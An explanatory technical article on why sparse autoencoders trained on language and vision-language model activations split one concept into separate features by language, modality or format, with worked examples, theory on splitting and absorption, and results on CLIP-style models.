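# Why sparse autoencoders split features by language, modality and format instead of meaning

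## What are sparse dictionaries, and what does it mean for one to split by source?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each dictionary entry, called a feature, stands for something a person can name, such as elephants, contract law or flattery. SAEs come from interpretability, the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs, and researchers now apply them to language models, image models and models that handle several media.

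Features are often narrower than the names people give them. A dictionary may have one feature for elephants in photographs and another for elephants in captions, or one for a topic in English and another for the same topic in Serbian. A concept's source is the kind of input it appears in, such as a medium, language, script, programming language or document format. A dictionary has a source split when it has different features for the same concept depending on the source.

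### Activations and directions

For each input, every layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers called its activation. Qian and Scherrer (2026) ran the main experiments in *Language Defaults Before Content* on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google language model with 34 layers. Each layer computes 2,560 numbers for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 2,560-dimensional space. A direction is a vector in that space, and adding it to an activation moves the point.

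The idea that directions carry meaning goes back to word vectors. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", so a single vector seems to stand for gender (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*). *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) generalized the idea, proposing that networks represent features of their input as directions and can represent more features than the space has dimensions, with some interference between them. On this view, an activation is a weighted sum of directions, and recovering the directions and weights would reveal which concepts the network was working with. A source can have a direction too, such as the step from an English word to its French translation, which Lee and colleagues list among the directions that researchers found in the language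 model Llama 2 7B.

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are, and collect counterexamples to the strong version. For instance, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports similar smooth shapes for age, temperature and colour in Llama 3.1 8B. A dictionary of straight directions may need several features to cover one such shape, so finding several features for one concept is not by itself evidence of a source split.

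### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE is an attempt to find the directions from activations alone, without a list of concepts drawn up beforehand. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list z of feature strengths, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = σ(E(x − b) + e)

x̂ = Dz + b

E is a matrix with one row per feature, D is a matrix whose columns are the features' directions, and b and e are constant offsets. The rule σ sets most entries of z to zero. A feature is active on an input when its entry stays above zero, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus the offset. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make a loss small over many activations:

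L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes the use of features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses a baseline from earlier work in which σ replaces negative numbers with zero and S adds up the strengths. This penalty keeps the number of active features small, but it also pushes every strength towards zero, because a weaker feature adds less to the sum.

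Two newer rules avoid this side effect. Under TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted, the encoder keeps the k largest entries and zeroes the rest. Since k fixes the number of active features, the loss needs only its first term. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU for SAEs. Under this rule, each feature has its own learned threshold, entries below the threshold become zero, and S counts the active features. Suppose four features receive raw scores of 5, 3, 0.9 and −2. TopK with k = 2 keeps the 5 and the 3. JumpReLU with thresholds of 4, 4, 0.5 and 0.5 keeps the 5 and the 0.9. Whether a feature stays active therefore depends on the other features' scores under TopK, but only on its own score and threshold under JumpReLU. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced a variant of TopK that fixes the total number of active features across a batch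 of inputs, so one input can use more than k features and another fewer.

The dictionaries are large, and few of their features are active at once. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) worked mainly with dictionaries of 16,384 features, of which about 22 were active per text at a middle layer of Gemma 3 27B. An SAE never reconstructs activations exactly, and, as Qian and Scherrer point out, any analysis of its features misses whatever it fails to reconstruct. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of their largest SAE, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

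Neither term of the loss measures meaning, so training will favour two elephant features, one per source, over one shared feature if the pair reconstructs activations at a lower loss.

### Labels, and the models under study

A trained feature has a direction and a serial number but no name. There are too many features to name by hand, so a language model usually reads the inputs that activated each one most strongly and writes a short description, called a label. Interpretability researchers and auditors look up labels in public directories such as Neuronpedia, and Karne notes that they rely on the labels to understand, audit or steer a model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an "ambitious dream" of a complete list of a model's features that would guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviour such as deception.

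*Position* (2025) defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. A label is a guess that its feature meets this standard, and the feature's strongest examples are weak evidence for that guess. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored well on an automatic test because the test mostly rewarded descriptions for covering the feature's examples and hardly penalised them for being too broad. The label "elephant" is also too broad for a feature that is active only for elephants in text.

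Studies of source splits use two kinds of model. A joint embedding model, such as CLIP for images and text or CLAP for audio and text, turns each whole input into one vector. Training moves the vectors of matching inputs, such as a photograph and its caption, closer together. A language model predicts text token by token and has an activation for every token at every layer. Some language models also accept images, which a separate component converts into vectors that the model processes alongside the text.

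### One elephant, two features

A photograph of an elephant at a river and the caption "An elephant drinks from a river" are parallel inputs, meaning that they have the same meaning but come from different sources. CLIP turns each into a vector, and an SAE trained on CLIP vectors gives each vector a short list of active features. If the same elephant feature appears in both lists, it is a shared feature. If feature 212 is active for the photograph and feature 3,077 for the caption, and the same thing happens with other elephant photographs and their captions, the dictionary has split the concept. The procedure is the same for languages, with a sentence and its translation as the parallel inputs.

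Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, formally define a dictionary as modality-split if no input from one modality shares an active feature with any input from another, even when the inputs are a matching pair. Trained dictionaries split to different degrees, with some coming near this extreme and others staying far from it.

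A feature can be active for one source only and still be no sign of a split. Add a second pair to the example, a photograph of a bridge with the caption "Workers built this bridge in 1890", and imagine a dictionary with five features, all equally strong when active:

| Feature | Elephant photo | Elephant caption | Bridge photo | Bridge caption | Share of energy from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
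| "text" | – | active | – | active | 0 |
| "elephant, in images" | active | – | – | – | 1 |
| "elephant, in text" | – | active | – | – | 0 |
| "bridge" | – | – | active | active | 0.5 |
| "past tense" | – | – | – | active | 0 |

The feature "text" represents the source itself. Real dictionaries contain many features like it. Karne gives "Cyrillic characters" and "Russian morphology" as examples of labels that describe a script or a language, and removes such features before testing the ones with labels about content. These features are legitimate, because the model may need information about an input's language or medium. "Past tense" represents a concept that only text has. A photograph has no verb tense, so there is no parallel input on which the feature should have been active. Only the two elephant features are a split, because both sources carry the concept and each has its own feature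 for it.

We can tell these cases apart by changing the input in two ways. The first is to change the content but keep the source, for example by replacing the elephant caption with the bridge caption. "Text" stays active, while "elephant, in text" turns off. The second is to change the source but keep the content, by replacing the elephant caption with the elephant photograph. "Elephant, in text" turns off even though the elephant is still there, and "elephant, in images" turns on. The second change is impossible for "past tense", which has no counterpart in photographs.

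### The modality score

The last column of the table is the modality score, which Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, use for dictionaries of images and text. It rests on energy, the average strength of a feature over a dataset, with inputs on which the feature is inactive counting as zero. The score is the share of a feature's energy that comes from images:

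modality score = image energy / (image energy + text energy)

Suppose a feature has strength 3 on 2 per cent of images and strength 2 on 1 per cent of captions. Its image energy is 0.06, its text energy is 0.02, and its score is 0.06/0.08, or 0.75. A score near 1 means the feature is active almost only on images, and a score near 0 means it is active almost only on text. The same ratio works for English and French, or for prose and code.

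The two sets of inputs should match in content. If the photographs showed many more elephants than the captions mentioned, a perfectly shared elephant feature would look like an image feature. Papadimitriou and colleagues avoid this by using COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

The score identifies source-specific features but doesn't explain why they are source-specific. Three features in the table score 0, but only "elephant, in text" belongs to a split. A score of 0.5 also doesn't prove that a feature carries one concept across sources, since a feature that was active for photographs of elephants and sentences about tax law could score 0.5 too. To check for this, Kaushik and colleagues use a second measure. For each feature, they take the images and texts that activate it, use a separate multimodal model to rate how similar the images are to the texts, and average the similarities,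 giving more weight to inputs that activate the feature strongly. A feature that isn't active for both sources gets 0.

### Overlap, and what to compare it with

The other basic measure, Jaccard overlap, applies to pairs of inputs instead of to features. It is the number of features active on both inputs divided by the number active on at least one. The overlap is 1 when the two inputs have the same active features and 0 when they share none. If two texts each have 22 active features and share 12, their overlap is 12/(22 + 22 − 12), or about 0.38.

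In the table, the elephant photograph and its caption have an overlap of 0. The bridge photograph and its caption share one of three features, an overlap of 0.33. The dictionary represents the bridge without any split, but the features "text" and "past tense" lower the overlap. The two captions are unrelated but have an overlap of 0.25 because both activate "text". A middling overlap between parallel inputs, or a similar one between unrelated inputs, therefore means little until the two are compared.

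Real dictionaries show the same effect. If two texts each activated 22 features chosen at random from 16,384, their expected overlap would be below 0.001. Karne found an average overlap of 0.13, or about five shared features out of 22, between English sentences and unrelated Russian sentences of similar length. Some features evidently respond to things that most sentences have in common. The average overlap between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase was 0.39, or about twelve features. Roughly five of those twelve would have been shared even if the sentences were unrelated, so comparing 0.39 only with random chance could make all of the overlap look like shared meaning. Without any baseline, 0.39 could look like a deep split.

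Baselines also differ so much between set-ups that raw overlaps from different studies cannot be compared. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports overlaps of about 0.6 between the 32 strongest features of different language models on the same text, against a random overlap of about 0.001. That baseline is close to what picking features at random would give, so it is much easier to exceed than one of 0.13. Choices within a single study also affect the overlap. Karne lists only the features active at a sentence's last token. When he instead took each feature's maximum over all tokens, overlaps rose close to 1 and no longer distinguished related from unrelated sentences. A dictionary with sixteen times as many features gave lower overlaps throughout.

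An upper reference point is just as necessary, because overlap falls even when the source stays the same. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared the features active on a noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" with those active on the same noun with one to five adjectives in front of it. Typically, 20 to 60 per cent of the noun's original features were no longer active. If a noun keeps 60 of 100 features and gains 40 new ones, the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43, even though the language and medium are unchanged. TopK makes some loss unavoidable, since each newly active feature displaces another.

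The natural upper reference point is therefore the overlap between a sentence and its paraphrase within one source. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) measures both ends of the scale by comparing each sentence with a paraphrase and with a random sentence in the same language and script. In Karne's data, an English sentence and its English paraphrase overlap by 0.63 on average, so the 0.39 overlap between English and Russian is about halfway between the values for unrelated sentences and paraphrases.

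### Counting features or weighing them

Jaccard overlap gives a barely active feature the same weight as a very strong one. A summary of a whole dictionary can also count features equally, or it can weight them by energy. Suppose a dictionary has 100 features, of which 90 are shared but rare, with an energy of 0.01 each, and 10 are source-specific and common, with an energy of 1 each. The source-specific features make up 10 per cent of the dictionary by count but 92 per cent by energy (10/10.9).

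Trained dictionaries can be about this lopsided. In one that Papadimitriou and colleagues trained on the joint embedding model SigLIP2, 512 of 4,096 features held about 99 per cent of the energy. In all four of their models, the division between image and text features looked sharper after they weighted features by energy. Dictionaries trained on language models also have a few very active features. In a JumpReLU dictionary of about 131,000 features, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found fewer than 80 that were active on more than a tenth of all tokens.

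Weighting features by energy shows what the reconstruction mostly consists of, but it can exaggerate a split. Features for the source itself are active on nearly every input from that source, so they have a lot of energy even though they don't divide any concept. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), which studies a relative of the SAE, found that most of the high-frequency features were language features. Counting has the opposite weakness, because it gives full weight to thousands of features that hardly contribute to the reconstruction and that a second training run often fails to reproduce. Yet some of these represent real but rare concepts, such as the one Papadimitriou and colleagues found for yaks. An auditor looking for a rare kind of harmful content may be looking for a feature like this, which has so little energy that a weighted average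 would barely show whether it had split.

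## Why does training on reconstruction reward splitting?

An SAE's loss scores each activation separately, and no term compares the features active on a photograph with those active on its caption. Training therefore produces a shared feature only where sharing reconstructs both with the lowest loss.

Using one feature for a concept across languages, modalities and formats often does not minimize the training loss. The model may represent the concept in different directions for different sources, and the sparsity rule may keep it for one source but remove it for another. One narrow feature can also replace two broad ones at a lower sparsity penalty.

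### One concept, two directions

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, analysed a simplified joint embedding model with n concepts. They assume that an image and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths z, but that each concept has one direction φ in images and another direction ψ in text, both of length 1:

image vector: x = z₁φ₁ + z₂φ₂ + … + zₙφₙ

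text vector: y = z₁ψ₁ + z₂ψ₂ + … + zₙψₙ

In CLIP and similar models, an image and its caption have different vectors, so the two directions cannot be equal for every concept. Lee, Kwon and colleagues also measured clear differences between matching image and text features.

The first result is for a dictionary with at least 2n features, trained on images and text together. The reconstruction loss is lowest when every φ and every ψ has its own feature, so "elephant" gets one feature for images and another for text. The proof assumes that concepts are so rare that an input hardly ever contains more than one, and that the SAE keeps only its strongest feature (TopK with k = 1). A photograph of an elephant is then a multiple of φ, which a single feature can reproduce exactly only if it points along φ. Reproducing the caption exactly requires a feature that points along ψ. With 2n features, every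 direction has an exact match, and the only remaining error comes from the rare inputs with several concepts.

The result assumes that only one feature is active per input, so the SAE cannot represent the photograph as "elephant" plus "image" and the caption as "elephant" plus "text". It therefore proves that splitting is best for an SAE that cannot combine features. Trained SAEs can combine dozens, and the result does not establish whether they benefit from doing so.

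A second theorem covers dictionaries with fewer than 2n features, where some directions have to share a feature. The best dictionary divides the directions into groups and gives each group the single direction that fits it best. If two directions have equal weight and the cosine of the angle between them is ρ, merging them adds 1 − ρ to the loss. The merger that adds the least loss is therefore between the two directions with the smallest angle, whatever they mean. Suppose the image and text directions for "elephant" have a cosine of 0.5, while the image directions for "elephant" and "rhinoceros" have a cosine of 0.7. Merging the two elephant directions adds 0.5 to the loss, and merging the two animals adds only 0.3. A dictionary that is short of features will then have one feature for large grey animals in photographs and still keep a separate one for elephants in text, so shrinking a dictionary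 does not fix a source split.

The weight of a direction in this theorem is the average square of its concept's strength when the concept is present. Merging a weak concept with a strong one adds little error, even when the angle between them is wide. If one of two directions has a tenth of the other's weight, merging them at a cosine of 0.5 adds about 0.07 to the error, compared with 0.5 if their weights were equal. The merged feature points almost exactly along the stronger direction, so nearly all of the error falls on the weaker concept.

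Lee, Kwon and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial vectors whose true directions they knew. The two sources shared 1,024 concepts, each with one direction per source, and each source had 512 concepts of its own, for a total of 3,072 directions. The SAE had 8,192 features and used 16 per input. When a concept's two directions were close but not identical, the SAE tended to merge them, and it reconstructed the vectors less accurately than two half-sized SAEs trained on one source each.

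In practice, a dictionary can merge directions that are close together even when it has features to spare. The dictionary here had 8,192 features, enough for every direction, so by the first result it should have kept them apart. Some features may never have become active, which Lee, Kwon and colleagues mention as a common reason why a dictionary has fewer usable features than its size suggests. The random noise in the artificial vectors may also have made close pairs harder to distinguish, since its typical length was about 0.8 and each concept direction had length 1.

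### What sharing would cost

An example makes it easier to judge the alternative that the first result rules out. Suppose the image and text directions for "elephant" have a cosine of 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees) and the concept has strength 1.

With one feature for each direction, the SAE reconstructs both inputs exactly. Each input activates one feature, and an L1 penalty, which sums the activation strengths, is 1.

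With one merged feature, the best direction m lies halfway between the other two, 30 degrees from each. The cosine of 30 degrees is 0.866, so the best approximation to either input is 0.866m. The squared error is 1 − 0.866² = 0.25, so each input loses a quarter of its squared length. Lee, Kwon and colleagues derived the general formula, (1 − ρ)/2, while studying training penalties that force sources to share features.

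The third option is to write each direction as a shared part plus a source part:

φ = 0.866m + 0.5d

ψ = 0.866m − 0.5d

Here d is a direction at right angles to m that points from text towards images. Feature strengths cannot be negative, so d and −d need separate features, one for "image" and one for "text". The reconstruction is exact again, but each input now has two active features, and the L1 penalty rises to 0.866 + 0.5, or about 1.37.

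| Dictionary | Features for one concept | Features for n concepts | Active features on an input with one concept | Squared error | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per direction | 2 | 2n | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One merged feature | 1 | n | 1 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Shared part plus source part | 3 | n + 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.37 |

For a single concept, the last row is a poor choice because it needs more features in the dictionary and more of them active. It improves when many concepts share the same source part. If 1,000 concepts all differ between images and text by the same d, the dictionary needs 1,000 shared features and two source features, for a total of 1,002 instead of 2,000.

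A shared dictionary needs one extra active feature per input, however many concepts the input contains. A photograph with ten concepts of strength 1 has ten active features in the split dictionary and eleven in the shared one. This raises a penalty that counts active features by 10 per cent, but it raises an L1 penalty by 37 per cent, from 10 to 13.66, because the "image" feature needs a strength of 5 to supply the source part of all ten concepts. TopK has no penalty term, but the source feature takes up one of the k places, which matters much more when k is 8 than when it is 64.

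These numbers are illustrative and assume that every concept has the same source part. If each concept differed between images and text in its own way, the shared dictionary would need 3n features, and splitting would be better on every measure. Real models presumably fall between these two cases.

The example suggests that SAEs should split less when k is large and more when the dictionary is wide. Kaushik and colleagues varied both on CLIP. They classified ImageNet photographs by comparing each photograph's active features with those of the class names, which works only if images and text share features. For a standard SAE with 2,048 features, accuracy rose from 28.7 to 35.7 per cent as k went from 16 to 64. Widening the dictionary to 8,192 features at k = 64 lowered accuracy to 30.4 per cent. They call the effect of width minimal and that of k significant. Both changes are in the expected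 direction, but a larger k also preserves more information about each input, which could raise accuracy even if the split stayed the same.

### A neutral direction that is active for one source

A concept can also split when its direction barely differs between sources. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that most features in their dictionaries were active almost only for images or almost only for text. They then tested each feature's direction as a classifier, by projecting images and captions onto it and checking how well the results separated the two. Many directions did hardly better than chance, especially in CLIP and in AIMv2, another model of images and text. This was puzzling, because one would expect a feature to be active for both images and text if its direction barely separates them.

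They attribute the mismatch to the sparsity rule. Suppose the elephant feature's raw score is typically 2.1 on elephant photographs and 1.9 on elephant captions. Scores vary so much across all photographs and captions that a gap of 0.2 is nearly useless for telling images from text. But if the feature activates only above a threshold of 2, it is active on the elephant photographs and inactive on the captions.

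Under TopK, a feature can be active on a photograph but not on its caption even if it scores the same on both. Suppose k = 32 and the feature scores 2 on each. If the 32nd-highest score is 1.8 for the photograph and 2.2 for the caption, the feature is active only on the photograph. Image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the embedding space, so other features can easily score higher on one than on the other. Papadimitriou and colleagues used BatchTopK, which applies one cut-off to a whole batch of inputs, so the splitting in their dictionaries must come from differences in the feature's own scores.

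Training can widen a small initial gap between photographs and captions. If the rule sets an elephant feature to zero on captions, the feature contributes nothing to their reconstruction, so training fits it to photographs alone. A second feature can then reduce the error that remains on elephant captions.

The sparsity rule is a plausible explanation, but the classifier test doesn't isolate it. The test uses the feature's decoder direction, while the encoder computes the scores with its own weights. An encoder can learn to respond more strongly to images even when the decoder direction is neutral, and the scores are then biased before the sparsity rule applies. Under either explanation, a modality score close to 0 or 1 doesn't show that the model itself represents the concept differently in images and text.

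### Feature splitting and absorption

Researchers knew of a similar effect before they studied sources. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer language model and described feature splitting, in which a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. Their best-known example involves base64, which writes data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Dorrell (2026) recounts in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that a single base64 feature split into separate features for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64.

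A feature can split into pieces that differ in form instead of topic. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, and looked for features that indicate a token's first letter. One dictionary had two features for L, one active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens starting with a capital. This is a small example of a source split. Chanin and colleagues did not consider it much of a problem, because both features were easy to find and a user might want the distinction.

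Chanin and colleagues were more worried about a second effect, which they named feature absorption, where a narrow feature takes over the role of a broad one on some tokens. One dictionary had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such tokens but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction included a component of the "starts with S" direction. This component was only about a fifth as large as in the "starts with S" feature, but the "short" feature was about five times as strong on this token, so it supplied a similar amount. When they removed the component, the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

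Training favors absorption because "short" always starts with S, so a dictionary with absorption can reconstruct the word equally well with one active feature instead of two. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 could occur only together with feature 0, the SAE learned a version of feature 0 that turned off whenever feature 1 was present. This exception was only in the encoder, and the decoder's direction for feature 0 was still correct.

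They then found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites average rates of up to about 0.35. Those rates depend on a separate classifier, which researchers train on labelled examples and use to judge where a feature is silent but should be active.

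The same arithmetic applies to sources. Suppose a dictionary has a broad "elephant" feature and a narrow one for elephants in Serbian sentences. Every input that activates the narrow feature also contains an elephant, so the SAE can activate one feature instead of two by leaving the broad one off for Serbian sentences. The broad feature would still look shared across languages, with a correct label and strong examples in English, French and German. None of those examples would show that it misses Serbian, so this gap is harder to notice than a clean split into two features.

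Absorption requires one concept to imply another, but a narrow feature can also replace separate features for two concepts when neither implies the other. For example, a feature for "elephant, in text" can replace features for "elephant" and "text", even though some captions don't mention elephants and some elephants appear in photographs. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tested the early suspicion that an L1 penalty leads SAEs to learn common combinations instead of the features that make them up. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the incentive under a penalty that counts active features, where a single feature for the combination can give the same reconstruction with fewer features active.

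Dorrell shows that under an L1 penalty, if the supply of features is unlimited, one of the best possible dictionaries has a separate feature for every data point. This is because whenever an input activates two features with different directions, a third feature that points straight at the input could reconstruct it equally well with less total strength. In the elephant example, the total falls from 1.37 to 1. Inputs that lie in the same direction from the SAE's offset can share a feature, and inputs very close to the offset need none, but this limit doesn't favor features that match concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives an extreme example, an artificial dataset on which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features has a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two.

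Real dictionaries are much smaller than their datasets, and Dorrell's analysis of this case is more favourable to sharing. He derives conditions that a dictionary must meet for no small change to lower its loss. Features that vary independently can meet them. Roughly, a pair of features meets them if each still covers its full range of strengths while the other is off. "Elephant" and "image" come close to this, so a dictionary that already has a shared elephant feature and separate source features might well keep them. But training has to reach that solution first, and a split dictionary can be just as stable.

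Features in a strict hierarchy cannot meet the conditions, because in an optimal dictionary no feature turns on only while another is active. A broad "elephant" feature that is active on Serbian sentences therefore cannot stably coexist with a separate feature for Serbian elephants. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) supports this by proving that hierarchies of concepts create solutions with absorption where training can settle. It argues that this is why absorption persists even with careful training.

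The conditions also depend on the data. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of features in an SAE for the language model GPT-2 small. He found no violations on OpenWebText, the web pages the SAE was trained on, or on English Wikipedia, but he did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, one feature that responded to French loan words in the training data was active widely on French Wikipedia, including every time a feature for "as" or "like" was active. Training on French would have favored rearranging that pair. How well the features fit a source therefore depends on the SAE's training data as well as on the model. Dorrell's conditions assume an ideal encoder and an L1 penalty, so they apply only approximately to TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries.

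*C²R* (2026), which proposes a new training penalty, attributes both splitting and absorption to objectives that score each input separately and don't enforce consistency across inputs. This explanation fits source splits well, since a photograph and its caption are two inputs, but it doesn't explain why a model would give the photograph and caption different directions.

### Does an unsplit dictionary exist?

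Even if training penalizes splitting only slightly, a dictionary without a split may still exist. Kaushik and colleagues prove that one does under two conditions, given n matching pairs of vectors (n now counts pairs of inputs, not concepts). The first condition is that the two vectors in each pair have a cosine similarity above some positive number. The second is that a fully split dictionary of p features reconstructs all 2n vectors exactly, with at most K active features each. Then there is another dictionary, with p + n features and at most K + 1 active per input, in which every matching pair shares at least one active feature.

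The proof builds this dictionary one pair at a time. In the elephant example, the photograph activates only φ and the caption only ψ, and the cosine between them is 0.5. The construction keeps φ and adds r, the part of ψ at right angles to φ, scaled to length 1. The caption's direction is then

ψ = 0.5φ + 0.866r

The caption now activates φ and r instead of ψ, and the photograph still activates φ, so both activate φ. When an image and its caption each have several active features, the proof requires an active image feature and an active text feature with a positive cosine. At least one such pair must exist, because otherwise the image and caption vectors could not point in similar directions. The same step applies to that pair, and repeating it for all n image-caption pairs adds n features.

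Kaushik and colleagues conclude that split dictionaries result partly from training on reconstruction alone, and are not just a sign that the linear representation hypothesis has failed. The theorem shows that vectors with a split dictionary can also have one without a split, but it doesn't show that an SAE of ordinary size could learn it. Their main dictionaries had 8,192 features, and they trained the ones for images on roughly three million image-caption pairs. Adding one feature per pair would turn thousands of features into millions.

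The new dictionary also has a higher loss. Both dictionaries reconstruct the vectors exactly, but the elephant caption now has two active features and an L1 penalty of 1.37 instead of 1, so training on reconstruction and sparsity would favour the split version. The theorem also guarantees only that a pair has at least one active feature in common, possibly a weak one. That feature is chosen by its angle in the proof, so it could stand for "outdoors" or for nothing recognisable, while "elephant" remains split.

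A shared dictionary can be compact only if the difference between sources repeats from one concept to the next, which the theorem doesn't assume. A few source features can then serve thousands of concepts, as in the example with n + 2 features.

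## How far do dictionaries separate images from text?

In joint embedding models, much of the difference between images and text is the same for every concept. *Mind the Gap* (2022) reported that CLIP's image and text vectors lie in two completely separate regions of the embedding space, and called this separation the modality gap.

### The modality gap

CLIP's vectors all have length 1, so they lie on the surface of a sphere. The image vectors cover only a small part of it, a narrow cone, and the text vectors occupy another cone. Papadimitriou and colleagues found the same arrangement in CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. In each model, two images or two texts had a higher cosine similarity on average than an image and a text. A common measure of the gap, which *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) uses, is the length of the difference between the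 two averages:

Δ = average image vector − average text vector

*Mind the Gap* traces the cones to the model's state before training. An encoder with random weights already maps its inputs into a narrow cone, and different random weights give a different cone, so the image encoder and the text encoder start apart. Training then puts little pressure on them to come together, because CLIP's contrastive loss rewards the model for matching a photograph to its own caption better than to other captions. If every text vector moved by the same vector c, a given photograph's dot products with all the captions would change by the same amount, and the captions' ranking would stay the same. Initialization cannot be the whole explanation, because *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) reports that a gap emerged even when training started without one. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal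 representation learning* (2026) concludes that the field still lacks a mechanistic account.

The gap matters for an SAE because the standard design has a single offset b for both media. If b lies halfway between the two averages, every image vector still contains Δ/2 and every text vector −Δ/2, and the features have to represent this difference. A pair of source features could do so for all concepts, but some mismatch would remain. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) found that the difference in averages explains most of the gap, but that the mismatch between the two sets of vectors also reflects information that only one medium carries. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) argue in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* that an image vector cannot be completely rebuilt from text directions because the two media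 have different geometries. Still, a largely shared dictionary with some extra features for each medium looks feasible on this evidence.

### Scores at the two extremes

Trained dictionaries look quite different. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on 600,000 vectors of COCO photographs and captions from the same four models. They compared five dictionary methods and chose BatchTopK, which reconstructed the vectors slightly better than the others at the same sparsity. They then computed each feature's modality score, the share of its energy that comes from images.

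In all four models, the scores were concentrated at 0 and 1, although some features clustered around 0.5. The features near 0 or 1 accounted for nearly all of the energy.

Part of this energy probably belongs to features for the medium itself. In Papadimitriou and colleagues' classifier test, the directions that perfectly separated images from text generally had very high energy. But the unweighted scores also cluster at the extremes, and a few strong medium features would hardly affect those scores because they count thousands of features equally.

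A split could also be an accident of one training run. To test this, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on SigLIP2 with different random seeds. For each pair of dictionaries, they matched features one to one for the highest total similarity between their directions, and used the average similarity to measure stability. Stability was only 0.16 across all 4,096 features, but 0.92 across the 512 features with the most energy, which held about 99 per cent of the total energy. These high-energy features tend to represent common content such as "red" or "two women", while the unstable remainder includes features for rare content such as Valentine's Day hearts.

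They also varied the training data in seven steps, from five images per text to five texts per image. Increasing the share of images or text produced more features of that kind, but the strongest features of both kinds stayed much the same. This result is qualitative because it is based on two-dimensional maps of the dictionaries, in which larger dots stand for more energy.

The results across seeds and data mixtures make it unlikely that chance or lopsided data caused the split among strong features. But the split could still come from the SAEs rather than the model, because every run used the same kind of loss and the same sparsity rule. For weak features the training data clearly matters, and the number of features a dictionary devotes to each medium depends as much on the mixture as on the model.

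*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found split dictionaries, each 25 times as wide as the embedding, in the same four models. This confirmation is only partly independent because Thomas Fel is an author of both studies.

### Features that are active at least once

A more lenient way of counting gives a milder picture. Kaushik and colleagues ran 10,000 image-caption pairs through their standard TopK dictionaries and recorded whether each feature was ever active on an image and ever active on a text:

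| Model and data | Images only | Text only | Both | Never active | "Both" as share of active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, COCO | 2,118 | 652 | 5,364 | 58 | 66% |
| SigLIP2, CC3M | 1,590 | 2,234 | 3,206 | 5,258 | 46% |
| AIMv2, CC3M | 232 | 231 | 2,152 | 9,673 | 82% |

CC3M is a collection of web images with captions. By this count, most of the active features in CLIP and AIMv2 are shared, whereas by modality score most features in both models belong to one medium. Both findings can be true, because a feature that is active on 500 photographs and one caption counts as "both" but has a modality score of 500/501, or 0.998, if it is equally strong each time. The dictionaries also differ in sparsity rule and size, and nearly four fifths of the AIMv2 features were never active, so the difference in measure may not explain the whole discrepancy.

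Neither count measures whether the shared features carry enough meaning to connect a picture with a word. Kaushik and colleagues' classification task is a more direct test of this, because it works only if photographs and class names share features.

| Model | CIFAR-10, original vectors | CIFAR-10, SAE features | ImageNet, original vectors | ImageNet, SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6% | 65.7% | 68.6% | 30.3% |
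| SigLIP2 | 93.9% | 91.8% | 68.6% | 45.1% |
| AIMv2 | 97.6% | 96.3% | 74.5% | 44.3% |

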